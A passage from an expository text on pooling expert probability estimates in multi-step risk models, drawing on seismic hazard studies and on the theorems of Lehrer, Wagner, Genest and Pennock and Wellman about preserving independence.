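where N is the number of earthquakes expected at magnitude m. Suppose an expert finds two lines plausible, one with a = 4 and b = 1, the other with a = 3 and b = 0.8. Both give 0.1 earthquakes a year at magnitude 5. Combining the first a with the second b gives one a year, ten times what either line implies. The 1980s study asked for a and b and for the uncertainty in each, and Sobel writes that this procedure produced very large uncertainties at high magnitudes. For the update, Livermore asked instead for the number of earthquakes at two magnitudes. The experts' preferred values hardly changed, but the revised seismicity inputs cut the mean hazard about fivefold at shaking of 0.2g, a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. The drop shows how much a mean can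 owe to the extremes of its inputs, though the experts also had better data summaries in front of them the second time.

The NRC followed the same principle with a single panel when it estimated how often reactors would lose cooling water through a break. It first combined each panelist's answers about the contributing causes into that person's total frequencies for each reactor type, then aggregated those totals across the panel. Murray and colleagues also keep each expert's estimates together in their model of AI misuse.

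### One expert and the mean

The Livermore and EPRI studies gave noticeably different mean hazard curves for most eastern sites, while their median curves were much closer. The disagreement caused enough alarm that the NRC, the US Department of Energy (DOE) and EPRI appointed a committee to recommend better procedures. The committee's report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), attributes the disagreement largely to the studies' inputs and how they handled them.

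One Livermore ground-motion expert, listed as attenuation expert 5, accounted for a good part of the difference between the Livermore and EPRI results. DOE's *Summary of LLNL/EPRI Ratio for Peak Ground Acceleration* (1992) compares the two studies' median curves at 0.2g with and without this expert. At the middle-ranking site, Livermore's median was 1.67 times EPRI's with all five experts and 1.06 times without expert 5. The average ratio across sites fell from 2.78 to 1.69 without that expert. One member of a small panel can therefore shift even the median, the measure on which the two studies disagreed least.

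Means are more sensitive to a single high estimate, because hazard estimates range over several powers of ten and an arithmetic mean stays close to the highest. In the three-step chain, expert 1 supplies 0.256 of the 0.26, and setting expert 2's estimate to zero would have little effect. Budnitz and colleagues warn that, under equal weights, one indefensibly high estimate can outweigh all the others and produce a result that even the expert who gave that estimate doesn't consider representative of the field.

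Their remedy is to weight the experts to represent the whole scientific community rather than the panel. If a panel of five represents a community of nine in which nobody else shares the outlier's view, the outlier should get a weight of 1/9 and each of the others 2/9. When the outlier's output is 0.512 and each of the others' is 0.008, these weights lower the linear output pool from 0.109 to 0.064. They would reduce an expert's weight only if the expert's interpretation is far from the others' and the expert cannot support it with data or reasoning, and only after the experts have debated the evidence face to face.

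This remedy has its own bias, because in practice it will mostly remove high estimates and so lower the reported risk. Budnitz and colleagues see no reason to reduce the weight of an expert who barely affects the final answer, and an unusually low estimate barely affects a mean. Removing a high estimate is justified when the estimate is a blunder, but is a serious mistake when the expert who gave it has noticed something the others missed.

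### Mean or median

An analyst could instead keep the experts' models whole and report the median of the results. Some hazard analysts prefer the median because it is more stable. The choice between mean and median matters most for the strongest shaking. In Sobel's tables for the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the mean probability of exceeding 50 cm/s² is 2.7 times the median, and the ratio rises to ten at 1,000 cm/s², roughly the acceleration of gravity. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, which covers thirty site studies, uses the ratio of mean to median as one of its measures of uncertainty.

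The median is stable because it ignores how far away the other estimates lie. If three experts put a harm at 0.008 and two put it at 0.512, the median is 0.008, and it would be the same if those two had said 0.01. The mean is about 0.21. Someone weighing the cost of a safeguard needs the mean, because expected damage is an average over all the possibilities. *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* recommends the mean whenever a decision requires a single figure, because it fits modern interpretations of probability and the precedents of safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. EPRI (1990) also used the mean frequency to define the earthquake hazard for designing a new generation of reactors.

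The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter of a review of Budnitz and colleagues' recommendations, gives a further argument against the median. Analysts divide uncertainty into chance variation, which goes inside each hazard curve, and epistemic uncertainty, which spreads the curves apart. The division is partly arbitrary. One analyst might give a harm a probability of 0.01, while another might describe a 1% chance that the harm is certain and a 99% chance that it is impossible. The mean is 0.01 in both cases, but the median is 0.01 in the first and zero in the second. A decision based on the median therefore depends on how the analyst chooses to present the uncertainty.

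Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva find that practitioners still interpret logic-tree results in two irreconcilable ways, one of which relies on the mean hazard. The better arguments favor using the mean for making the decision, provided that readers can also see the disagreement behind it.

Seeing the disagreement matters most when the results have two peaks. In the three-step chain, the mean of 0.26 is far from both experts' results, 0.512 and 0.008. At 50 attempts a year and $1 million per success, expert 1 expects damage of $25.6 million a year and expert 2 expects $0.4 million. The regulator with a $10 million ceiling would therefore forbid the activity on expert 1's view and allow it on expert 2's. For such cases, the National Academies suggest showing the decision-maker a mean hazard curve for each expert, to make clear how the decision would change if a different expert were making it.

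The individual curves also help in deciding whether to wait for better evidence. According to the National Academies, the present mean is sufficient if nobody expects to learn much during the life of the project. If the mean might change later, a builder has reason for caution, because strengthening a finished plant costs far more than the builder would gain from learning that it was safer than necessary. The experts' current spread is only a rough guide to how much the mean might change, because using it that way assumes that future evidence will prove one of the present experts right.

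## The case against any pooling formula

Node-first pooling and output pooling both average the experts' probabilities, and some statisticians think averaging is the mistake. An average depends only on the experts' numbers and their weights, so it doesn't account for how much the experts' knowledge overlaps or what the decision maker believed before asking them.

### Experts' answers as evidence

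Winkler's *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968) describes a decision maker who knows little about a quantity, consults several experts and then needs one distribution for a Bayesian analysis. One solution, which Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, trace to Morris and to Lindley (who also objected to deriving pooling rules from axioms), is to treat the experts' statements as data, much as a scientist treats instrument readings. The decision maker starts with a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' theorem. For one step of a risk model:

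posterior odds = prior odds × P(these answers, if the step happens) ÷ P(these answers, if it does not)

The decision maker has to supply the likelihood, which gives the two probabilities of the experts' answers. It must describe how far each expert tends to err and how much the experts rely on the same evidence.

Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, set error aside and study overlap. They define an expert as someone who once had the same information and beliefs as the decision maker and has since learned more. A decision maker who heard only that expert would adopt the expert's probability. If two such experts give answers that are independent once the outcome is fixed, then

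combined log-odds = expert 1's log-odds + expert 2's log-odds − prior log-odds

The formula subtracts the prior once because both experts' figures already include it. Suppose the prior is 0.1 and both experts say 0.3. Each expert's private evidence multiplies the odds by about 3.9, so together they multiply the odds by about 15, and the combined probability is 0.62. The linear and logarithmic pools both give 0.3, whatever the weights.

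In the three-step chain, expert 1 gives step 1 a probability of 0.8 and expert 2 gives it 0.2. With a prior of 0.5, the formula gives 0.5, as does either pool. With a prior of 0.2, it gives 0.8, because expert 2's probability equals the prior and only expert 1 has learned something that changes it.

Under this definition, a weighted average of two experts is incoherent unless they always agree. Suppose the decision maker plans to average the two answers and has heard only expert 1, who says 0.8. The decision maker now believes 0.8, so the final answer must average 0.8 over everything expert 2 might say, which requires expert 2's answer to average 0.8. The same argument with the experts swapped gives the matching requirement for expert 1. Both requirements can hold only if the two answers are always equal. A linear formula can still be coherent if it gives the prior a negative weight. For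 example, if the prior is worth two trials of some process and each expert has watched eight separate trials, each expert gets a weight of 10/18 and the prior gets −2/18.

Overlap in the experts' evidence moves the combined probability back towards their average. Dawid and colleagues work out a case with two equally well-informed experts and normally distributed evidence. Each expert's log-odds gets a weight of 1/(1 + ρ) and the prior's gets −(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the experts' evidence given the outcome. For the two experts who say 0.3, the combined probability is 0.62 at a correlation of zero and 0.40 at a correlation of 0.5, and it approaches 0.3 as the correlation approaches one.

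Dawid and colleagues call their definition of an expert somewhat restricted. People on a real panel differ in outlook as well as in information, and they make mistakes. In *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, Kahn (2012) allows for each expert's bias, calibration and accuracy, and for dependence between experts, and obtains a weighted logarithmic pool. A Bayesian may therefore derive a pooling formula from stated assumptions about the experts, but different assumptions would give a different formula.

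### One effect per expert

A risk model needs a likelihood that covers several steps at once. A simple one is hierarchical:

log-odds of expert i's estimate at step j = step effect j + expert effect i + noise

The step effect is what the decision maker wants to know. The expert effect raises or lowers all of one person's answers together, perhaps because that person thinks attackers are unusually capable. This creates the within-expert correlation that makes pooling before propagation give a different result from pooling after it. Noise is the variation that remains in an expert's answer at a single step. Modeling experts who all rely on the same report would require another term, shared among them.

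In the three-step chain, expert 1's answers all have log-odds of +1.39 and expert 2's all have −1.39. Expert effects of those sizes, with every step effect at zero, fit the answers exactly. If the two experts' effects cancel, each step has log-odds of zero, or a probability of 0.5, and the chain gives the node-first answer of 0.125. But both experts may run high, or both low, and then the estimates for all three steps are wrong in the same direction. Allowing for that shared error raises the probability of harm above 0.125.

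How much it rises depends on the standard deviation of expert effects in the population from which the two experts came. For a decision maker with no prior view of the steps, and with noise left out, the probability of harm is

- 0.163 if the standard deviation is 1
- 0.225 if it is 1.96, the value estimated from these two experts
- 0.281 if it is 3, which is above even the linear output pool of 0.26.

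Two experts provide very little evidence about which of these is right. A conventional 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from two observations runs from about 0.45 to about 32 times the estimate. The Bayesian answer therefore depends mostly on what the decision maker assumes about experts in general. A single effect per expert also captures only that expert's general tendency to give high or low estimates. For the two experts who both reach 0.16 from opposite inputs, this model gives at least 0.25, so, like node-first pooling, it replaces the figure they agree on with a higher one.

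Wilson and colleagues built a hierarchical model for single events that accounts for overlap among experts by grouping those who reason alike. Their example, based on a British flooding study, simulates ten experts' probabilities that a pump will fail. Eight are between 0.33 and 0.49, and the other two are 0.09 and 0.11. The plain average is 0.35, but the model gives 0.30 because it treats the eight as partly repeating one another. The result stays close to the decision maker's prior if the model assumes that experts scatter widely around the true value, and hardly depends on the prior if it assumes tight agreement.

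The model also assumes that the experts' probabilities center on the true probability. If a whole profession is wrong in the same direction, consulting more of its members will not correct the error, so Wilson and colleagues interpret the result as an estimate of what the population of experts believes. They leave to future work how to share information across one expert's answers to different questions, which is necessary for modeling a chain of steps.

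The approach can still work with a small panel. Wilson and colleagues ran a companion model for continuous quantities on 45 past elicitation studies, with standard settings and no grouping, and it scored better than equal weights in most of them. Those tests treated each quantity separately, so they offer little guidance on how strongly to link the steps of a risk model.

### Reporting the disagreement

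A decision maker could keep the whole set of answers instead of combining them. Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, argue that it is unreasonable to demand one exact probability in every situation, since data usually justify only an interval. For the three-step chain, the set is 0.512 and 0.008, so the experts' disagreement stays visible.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule for acting on such a set: an action is admissible if it has the best expected result under at least one probability in the set. Suppose, as before, that attackers make 50 attempts a year and each success costs $1 million. A ban on the activity would cost $10 million a year in lost benefits, and a safeguard would cost $3 million a year and halve the damage. The expected annual costs, in millions of dollars, are

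| Option | Expert 1 (0.512) | Expert 2 (0.008) | Linear output pool (0.26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 25.6 | 0.4 | 13.0 |
| Safeguard | 15.8 | 3.2 | 9.5 |
| Ban | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Expert 1 would choose the ban and expert 2 would do nothing. Both options are admissible, but the rule gives no way to choose between them, which is the main weakness of reporting a set. The safeguard is not admissible because neither expert would choose it, although it is best on average.

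Levi's own version adds to the set every weighted average of its members, which makes the safeguard admissible too. Kyburg and Pittarelli object that this can make the decision maker more indecisive than necessary, and that the averages may conflict with what everyone accepts. Their example is a coin whose probability of heads lies somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, tossed twice independently. The probability of two heads is between 0.01 and 0.25, and averaging the extreme cases gives 0.13. They construct a pair of bets that are fair at the averaged odds, but the person offering those odds loses in the long run if the true probability of heads is strictly between 0.1 and 0.5. If it is exactly 0.1 or 0.5, the expected loss is zero. The averaged odds are therefore safe for someone who is sure that one of the two extremes is correct, and a linear output pool similarly assumes that one of the experts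 is right throughout.

The statistician Leonard Savage's group minimax rule, which Kyburg and Pittarelli also discuss, reaches a decision without weights. For each option, it calculates how far the expected cost exceeds that of the best available option in each expert's view, and takes the largest excess. It then picks the option for which this figure is smallest. In the table, the largest excess is $15.6 million for doing nothing, $9.6 million for the ban and $5.8 million for the safeguard, so the rule picks the safeguard. Because the result depends only on the most dissatisfied expert for each option, one extreme member of a large panel can decide it.

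An analyst who reports a range instead of a pooled value must still choose whether to take it before or after propagation. For the two experts who both conclude 0.16, the range of final answers is just that value. But their estimates for each step run from 0.2 to 0.8, and carrying those bounds through the model gives a range from 0.04 to 0.64. In the three-step chain, both methods give 0.008 to 0.512, because one expert gives the lowest estimate at every step and the other gives the highest. Bounds taken step by step are never narrower than the range of the experts' own products, and they are wider whenever different experts supply the extremes. One defect of the range of final answers is that adding an expert can widen it but never narrow it.

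### A distribution built by discussion

In its 1997 recommendations on earthquake hazard, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) relied on managed argument between experts. For the most contentious questions, it recommended a technical facilitator/integrator, usually two or three people who between them understand the science, the calculations and how to question experts. They run workshops, question the experts individually and take responsibility for the final distribution.

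The experts must act as evaluators and weigh every serious hypothesis, including those they dislike. Other scientists can attend as proponents, who argue for a particular hypothesis, or as resource experts, who know a particular dataset. Each evaluator then gives a personal judgment, followed by an estimate of how the informed scientific community would see the question.

That second answer reflects the kind of agreement SSHAC wants. The committee's own summary, *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998), distinguishes agreement on a value, or on a probability distribution for it, from agreement that a composite distribution fairly represents the panel or the wider community. The committee aims for agreement that the distribution represents the wider community, which it thinks may be the easiest kind to reach, because scientists who cannot agree about earthquakes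 can often agree about how divided their field is.

The distrust of mechanical weights comes from earlier studies, in which sponsors had fixed the aggregation scheme in advance. Budnitz and colleagues accept equal weights only if the experts are equally informed and credible, and either independent or about equally dependent on one another. Independence is unrealistic for people with similar training, so the SSHAC facilitator tries to make the dependence equal by giving everyone the same data and arguments, rather than modeling it as a Bayesian would. Equal weights are then a result of the process, and the committee drops them if they misrepresent the field. In one past study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would strike throughout the northeastern United States. The committee would reduce the weight of such an outlier.

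Discussion alone doesn't settle whether to pool before or after running the model. SSHAC assumes that a study can treat its issues separately. In its example of a bridge in Illinois, the analyst holds workshops on the dates and sizes of prehistoric earthquakes and relies on published work for everything else. If a facilitator brought the two experts in the three-step chain to an agreed 0.5 at each step and multiplied, the answer would be 0.125, the same as node-first pooling. But the facilitator also has to isolate the sources of disagreement, and might find that the whole dispute is about whether the attackers are highly skilled. That question can then become a node of its own, which nobody could have identified by applying a formula to the experts' original numbers. If the group settles on a probability of 0.4 that the attackers are highly skilled, with expert 1's figures applying if so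 and expert 2's if not, the probability of harm is 0.4 × 0.512 + 0.6 × 0.008, or about 0.21.

The procedure is expensive. The guidance that the NRC published is meant for sponsors who can spend a million dollars or more, and the National Academies expected almost nobody to use the full version except for major critical facilities. (SSHAC offers three cheaper levels, in which one integrator does the evaluating, with or without workshops.) Meetings also introduce biases. Wilson and colleagues warn that vocal experts can dominate and that people may defer to senior participants. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, add that groups can become overconfident or polarized, and that a person with unique information often fails to get it across. SSHAC's rules address some of this, for example by requiring listeners to explain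 an argument back to the person who made it. But experts who have spent months on the same data and arguments are no longer independent, so their agreement at the end is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Asking about the harm directly

Experts often have a view of the final harm as well as of the steps, and the two may conflict. Bayesian melding, which Poole and Raftery introduced in 2000, uses both. As de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2021), in *Combining probability distributions*, describe it, the analyst carries the distribution for the inputs through the model to get an implied distribution for the output, and separately obtains a direct distribution for the output. A logarithmic pool combines the two:

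melded distribution ∝ (implied distribution)^α × (direct distribution)^(1 − α)

The analyst works backwards from the melded output to find an input distribution that agrees with it. Melding does use a pooling formula, but the formula reconciles two assessments of one quantity, and both may come from the same person.

Suppose a harm either happens or doesn't, and each of the three steps leading to it has a conditional probability of 0.5. The steps then imply a probability of harm of 0.125 (odds of 1 to 7), while the panel's direct estimate, based on incident records, is 0.02 (odds of 1 to 49). With α at one half, the melded odds are the geometric mean of the two, about 0.054, which gives a probability of 0.051. To carry this result back to the steps, the analyst lowers the probability that all three happen from 0.125 to 0.051 and raises the probability of every other combination of outcomes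 by a common factor. The conditional probabilities of the steps become 0.46, 0.41 and 0.27. The third falls most only because of the arithmetic, since step 1 often happens without the harm, but step 3 always leads to the harm once the first two steps have happened. An expert who knows that defenders usually stop attackers at step 1 would spread the correction differently.

Melding also depends on having separate evidence for the direct estimate. If an expert reached 0.02 by multiplying rough figures for the same steps, the estimate adds nothing new, and melding counts those figures twice. The choice of α matters too. Poole and Raftery set it to one half because the same experts had assessed both distributions, using different evidence. De Carvalho and colleagues give α a prior distribution and try to learn it from data, but find that some combinations of priors and data are not enough to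 determine it. If a harm has never happened, there are no outcome data from which to learn α.

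## Independence between steps after pooling

An expert considers two steps independent if learning whether one happened would not change their probability for the other. Experts can agree that steps are independent even if they disagree about every number in a risk model. Suppose the three steps in the running example are the failures of three safeguards, each of which can fail whether or not the others do. Expert 1 gives each failure a probability of 0.8, expert 2 gives each 0.2, and both consider the failures independent.

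A linear pool of their complete models does not preserve that agreement. Each model covers eight possible worlds, one for each combination of safeguards failing or holding, and the pool averages the experts' two probabilities for each world. The result is 0.26 for the world where all three fail, 0.26 for the world where none does, and 0.08 for each of the other six. If the failures were independent, each with the pooled probability of 0.5, all eight worlds would have probability 0.125. Neither expert thinks that one failure makes the next likelier, but the pooled probability of failure rises from 0.5 for the first safeguard to 0.68 for the second if the first fails, and to 0.765 for the third if both fail. These are the same figures that output pooling gave before, and they rise because each failure shifts weight to expert 1. If the first safeguard holds, the pooled probability that the second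 fails drops to 0.32. In a longer chain, further failures move the probability closer to expert 1's figure, and it reaches 0.79 at the fourth step. With ten such steps, the linear pool gives the harm a probability of about 0.054, while multiplying ten averages of 0.5 gives about 0.001.

The gap between the pooled probability of two steps and the product of their averages is again the covariance. For two experts with weights w and 1 − w it is

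w × (1 − w) × (a₁ − a₂) × (b₁ − b₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the experts' figures for the first step and b₁ and b₂ their figures for the second. It is zero only if one expert has all the weight or if the experts agree about at least one of the steps. The effect is an old discovery: Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, trace it to the statistician Yule in 1903.

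### Laddaga's objection and the dictator theorems

In the mid-1970s the philosopher Keith Lehrer proposed that groups combine their probabilities by a weighted average, with weights from repeated rounds in which members assess one another's expertise. Robert Laddaga objected in 1977 that any such average can make events dependent even when every member considers them independent. He thought this a serious defect, because people usually decide on theoretical grounds which events are independent, before they assign any probabilities.

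Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, replied by working out what Laddaga's demand would cost. They considered a group that assigns probabilities to at least three mutually exclusive possibilities and wants a rule with these features:

- The group's probability for a possibility depends only on the members' probabilities for that possibility.
- If every member gives a possibility zero, so does the group.
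- If every member considers two events independent, so does the group.

The only rules that qualify are those that always adopt the opinions of one particular member, called a dictator. Laddaga had endorsed a condition equivalent to the one about zeros, so he could not easily reject that one.

The first half of the proof is the classic result that a rule with the first two features must be a weighted average. Wagner (2014) sets it out step by step in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*. Suppose every member moves all the probability they had given to world 1 to world 2 and leaves world 3 alone. The group's probabilities must add up to one before and after the move. World 3 contributes the same amount each time and world 1 now contributes nothing, so the group's new probability for world 2 must equal the sum of its old probabilities for worlds 1 and 2. Pooling a sum must therefore give the sum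 of the pooled parts, and the only non-negative functions that do this multiply each member's probability by a fixed weight and add up the results.

The second half uses the covariance. If a weighted average gives some member a weight w strictly between zero and one, suppose that member holds expert 1's opinions and everyone else holds expert 2's. All of them consider the steps independent, but the pooled probability that the first two both happen exceeds the product of their pooled probabilities by 0.36 × w × (1 − w), which is not zero. Lehrer and Wagner use different numbers and also find that independence requires w × (1 − w) = 0, so w must be 0 or 1.

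Dietrich and List credit Wagner (1984) with the later, general result that no event-by-event rule preserves independence, except degenerate ones such as dictatorship. Genest (1984), in *Pooling operators with the marginalization property*, drops the condition about zeros and requires only that an event's pooled probability not depend on how finely the other possibilities are divided. The rule must then be a weighted sum of the experts' distributions and one fixed distribution that does not depend on their judgments. If the rule must also preserve independence, it either follows one expert or always returns the fixed distribution, which can assign only probabilities of zero or one. This preserves independence trivially, because any event with such a probability is independent of every other event.

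Neither result covers the logarithmic pool, because its rescaling makes the pooled probability of one event depend on the experts' opinions about others. In 1987 Genest and Wagner extended the impossibility to a class of rules that includes the logarithmic pool. As Pennock and Wellman report it, the theorem covers every rule under which the relative probability of two worlds depends only on the experts' opinions about those two worlds. With five or more worlds, such a rule can preserve every independence the experts agree on only if it follows a single expert. Two yes-or-no steps make four worlds and three make eight, so the theorem applies to nearly every risk model.

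### What the logarithmic pool keeps

Despite that theorem, the logarithmic pool handles the three safeguards without trouble. The geometric mean of the two experts' probabilities is 0.064 for every one of the eight worlds. For the world where all three fail, for example, it is the square root of 0.512 × 0.008, and for a world with two failures it is the square root of 0.128 × 0.032. Rescaling raises each to 0.125, so the pooled failures are independent and the probability of harm is 0.125, the same as with node-first pooling. (The earlier figure of 0.084 came from pooling only "harm" and "no harm", which merges seven of the worlds into one before the experts' opinions are combined.)

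The result agrees with node-first pooling when every expert considers the steps independent. Each expert's probability for a world is then a product with one factor per step. A weighted geometric mean of products is the product of the weighted geometric means, so the pooled distribution also has one factor per step, and each factor is the logarithmic pool for that step.

To test how far this extends, Pennock and Wellman replace the single demand to preserve independence with several demands of different strength. The strictest covers every pair of events, including compounds such as "step 3 happens without step 7" paired with "step 7 happens, or step 4 happens without step 2". They think such independence gives a modeler very little information, and a causal diagram cannot represent it. A milder demand covers only pairs of steps. They split it in two, according to whether the experts think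 the two steps would remain independent once other steps were known. The last demand concerns the whole model. If every expert thinks that a step depends on the rest only through certain neighboring steps, the group should think so too. The table gives their results for rules that preserve unanimous opinions, have no dictator and fall within the class that Genest and Wagner studied.

| Agreed independence that the group must keep | Can such a rule keep it? |
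|---|---|
| Between any two events, including compounds | No |
| Between any two steps | No |
| Between two steps that at least one expert thinks become linked once other steps are known | No |
| Between two steps that every expert thinks stay independent whatever else is known | Yes, the logarithmic pool does |
| Between a step and the rest of the model, given the step's neighbors | Yes, the logarithmic pool does |

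The impossibility proof adapts the one from 1987. A rule in this class that keeps independence between steps must be a weighted sum of the experts' probabilities plus a constant. If the rule must also preserve unanimous opinions, the constant is zero and the rule is a linear pool, which fails even with two steps. Without the unanimity requirement, one other rule qualifies, which ignores the experts and gives every world the same probability.

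The logarithmic pool can make two independent steps dependent when both influence a later step and the experts disagree about that later step. In a variant of the running example, both experts regard steps 1 and 2 as independent. If both steps have happened, expert 1 gives step 3 a probability of 0.8 and expert 2 gives it 0.2. Otherwise, both give it 0.5. For each combination of outcomes for steps 1 and 2, the geometric means over the outcomes of step 3 add up to 0.16 if the experts agree about step 3, but only 0.128 if they disagree, because a geometric mean shrinks as opinions move apart. After rescaling, the pooled probability of step 2 is 0.44 if step 1 has happened and 0.5 if it has not, so the two steps are no longer independent.

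This pattern is common in risk models, where separate causes often lead to one effect. The link between the causes disappears if the experts agree on how the effect depends on them, for example because the effect happens by definition when both causes do. Otherwise, Pennock and Wellman's method builds the link into the model. The analyst removes the direction from the arrows in each expert's diagram, joins any two causes that share an effect, and keeps every connection found in any expert's diagram. A logarithmic pool preserves any independence that remains. Restoring the arrows can add more connections, and in bad cases the number of probabilities the model needs grows exponentially.

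A linear pool generally leaves no independence between steps, so a diagram of the pooled beliefs would join every step to every other. Ten independent yes-or-no steps need ten probabilities, while ten steps with every possible connection need 1,023. Pennock and Wellman therefore suggest keeping the experts' models separate and averaging their answers to each question, which is output pooling. They prove that even then, calculating a single pooled conditional probability is NP-hard, so no known method keeps computing time manageable for the worst large models. This is true even if all the experts draw the same diagram. The difficulty comes from models with many interlinked variables. For the three safeguards, the pooled conditional probabilities take two short multiplications and a division.

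Pennock and Wellman state that they do not claim the logarithmic pool is the preferred method, only that it is compatible with certain structures.

### Averaging within each node

Node-first pooling avoids these problems, because it keeps every independence in the agreed diagram, even in the variant where two causes share an effect.

The drawback is that the pooled result can depend on which way the analyst draws the arrow between two events. Pennock and Wellman show this with linked events A and B. One expert gives A a probability of 0.2, and gives B 0.4 if A happens and 0.6 if it does not. The other gives A 0.8, and gives B 0.8 if A happens and 0.3 if it does not. With an arrow from A to B, the averages are 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B given A, so the probability that both happen is 0.3.

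Now suppose each expert describes the same beliefs starting with B. Their probabilities for B are 0.56 and 0.7, and their probabilities for A given B are about 0.14 and 0.91. The averages are 0.63 and about 0.53, so the pooled probability of both events rises to 0.333. A linear pool of the complete models gives 0.36 whichever event comes first.

Pennock and Wellman prove that switching to another formula does not help. If the pooled beliefs may depend only on the experts' overall beliefs, not on the order in which the experts state them, then any rule that works within each node and preserves unanimous opinions has a dictator.

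A defender of node-first pooling can reply that two panels with identical probabilities need not get the same pooled figures if they hold different views of what causes what. The arrows in a risk model usually run from causes to effects, or from earlier steps to later ones, and the experts have agreed on them. This reply works for an attack that unfolds in a fixed order. It works less well where the analyst chose the direction for convenience, for instance between the number of attackers and the skill of a typical attacker, since either could come first in the model. An analyst can check such a pair by running the calculation in both directions.

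### Accidental and causal independence

Lehrer and Wagner thought the right response to their theorem was to drop the demand that pooling preserve independence, because most independence interests no one. They give the example of people betting on a horse race. Suppose a bettor gives horses a, b and c probabilities of 1/9, 2/9 and 4/9 of winning, and the rest of the field 2/9. The probability that a or b wins is then 1/3, and the probability that b or c wins is 2/3. Both events occur only if b wins, which has probability 2/9. That is the product of 1/3 and 2/3, so the events are independent. No bettor would notice this or hold it as a belief about the horses. If every bettor's probabilities happened to make these events independent, nobody would have a reason to insist that the group's probabilities do so too.

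They make the same argument about competing scientific hypotheses, and about any case where people begin by assigning probabilities to mutually exclusive possibilities. In a footnote they allow that independence can matter in other situations, such as repeated trials of the same process, and that averaging then produces puzzling anomalies. The failures of three safeguards are much closer to repeated trials than to a horse race. An engineer may have good physical grounds for calling the failures independent, such as separate power supplies and maintenance crews, and may have designed the system to make them so.

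Dietrich and List similarly see no reason to preserve purely accidental independence, and find it more plausible to preserve only the independence that follows from the causal structure. Wagner (2009), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, offers a way to act on this distinction. The impossibility theorems apply to a rule fixed in advance for every possible set of opinions, as in Kenneth Arrow's theory of voting. A group can instead take the opinions its members actually hold, decide which independence matters, and look for a pooled distribution that preserves it. For the three safeguards, an easy way to do this is to multiply the pooled failure probabilities of 0.5, which is node-first pooling again.

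The 1987 theorem matters much less if we set accidental independence aside, because it requires a rule to preserve all independence, including the accidental kind. But the linear pool also fails to preserve independence among the three safeguards, and the logarithmic pool fails to preserve it between two separate causes of one effect. In both cases a modeler could have causal grounds for independence, so the racehorse argument does not justify either failure. A defender of output pooling has to show that the dependence introduced by pooling is right, or at least harmless.

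### When one step is evidence about the next

Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that the new dependence is irrational. Of two meteorologists with the same data, one gives rain in Riga tomorrow a probability of 0.4 and heads on today's toss of a biased coin 0.2, while the other gives them 0.55 and 0.6. Both are sure that the coin has nothing to do with the weather. Linear pooling gives "heads and rain" a probability of 0.205, but the pooled probabilities of heads and of rain multiply to 0.19.

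Elkin and Wheeler adapt an argument that Kyburg and Pittarelli had used against averaging. A gambler buys two tickets from the meteorologists, one for €20.50 that pays €100 on heads and rain, and another for €60.75 that pays €225 on tails and rain. Both prices are fair according to the pooled distribution. But if the meteorologists also hold that the coin toss and rain are independent, the tickets are worth €19 and about €64.13, so they have sold the pair for about €1.88 less than its value. A second pair of bets, priced on independence, is designed to lose them money according to the pooled distribution.

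The trap works only on people who use both the pooled distribution and independence. The meteorologists can escape it by giving up independence. Under the pooled distribution, the probability of rain is 0.475 before the toss, about 0.51 after heads and 0.45 after tails. Elkin and Wheeler reply that the meteorologists would then be willing to pay to learn how the coin landed before forecasting the weather, so anyone selling useless information could easily exploit them.

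That result does look absurd, and it comes from the weights. When the coin lands heads, the second meteorologist's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because that meteorologist gave heads a higher probability than the first did. The linear pool then applies the new weight to the weather too. Being right about a coin is poor evidence of being right about rain, so users should reject the pool's conclusion for these two questions.

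Failures of the three safeguards can be dependent after pooling even if the safeguards are different and physically separate. If the experts disagree only about how skilled the attackers are, the failure of the first safeguard is evidence of skill and a reason to worry more about the second. Similarly, if a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, its tosses are independent once its bias is known, but someone who does not know the bias should expect heads again after seeing heads. The linear pool treats the experts' figures as the two possible biases. Each expert's judgment of independence still holds in the pool, conditional on that expert being right.

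So the experts' agreement does not settle the matter, because "the safeguards fail independently" can be a claim about the machinery or about whether one failure should change the estimate for the other safeguard. Elkin and Wheeler's principle protects an agreed independence only if no expert changes their mind about it after learning that the others disagree about the numbers. This condition helps to separate the two claims. An analyst can test it by showing the experts one another's estimates and asking whether they would revise their figure for the second safeguard if the first one failed. If expert 2 would still give 0.2, because the disagreement about the first safeguard concerned a faulty part found only there, the dependence in the linear pool is spurious. If expert 2 would move towards 0.8, the product of the averages is too low.

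Elkin and Wheeler would avoid the choice by keeping both probability distributions as a set instead of averaging them. Independence then holds in each distribution, but acting on a set of probabilities can leave the decision-maker unable to choose between options.

Even where the dependence is right, an analyst has to be careful in using it, because it describes what a failure reveals and not what a failure causes. Suppose the operator replaces the first safeguard with a well-tested model that both experts agree fails with probability 0.3. It is tempting to put 0.3 in place of the pooled 0.5 and leave the later figures alone:

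0.3 × 0.68 × 0.765 = 0.156

But the figures of 0.68 and 0.765 included the weight that expert 1 gained when the old safeguard failed. Both experts give the new safeguard the same probability of failure, so its failure leaves their weights at 0.5. The chance that the remaining two safeguards both fail is then (0.64 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.34, and the probability of harm is 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102. The shortcut overstates the remaining risk by about half. An analyst who reports pooled conditional probabilities should therefore also keep the experts' separate models and rerun them whenever a step changes.

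## Answers that change with how events are divided

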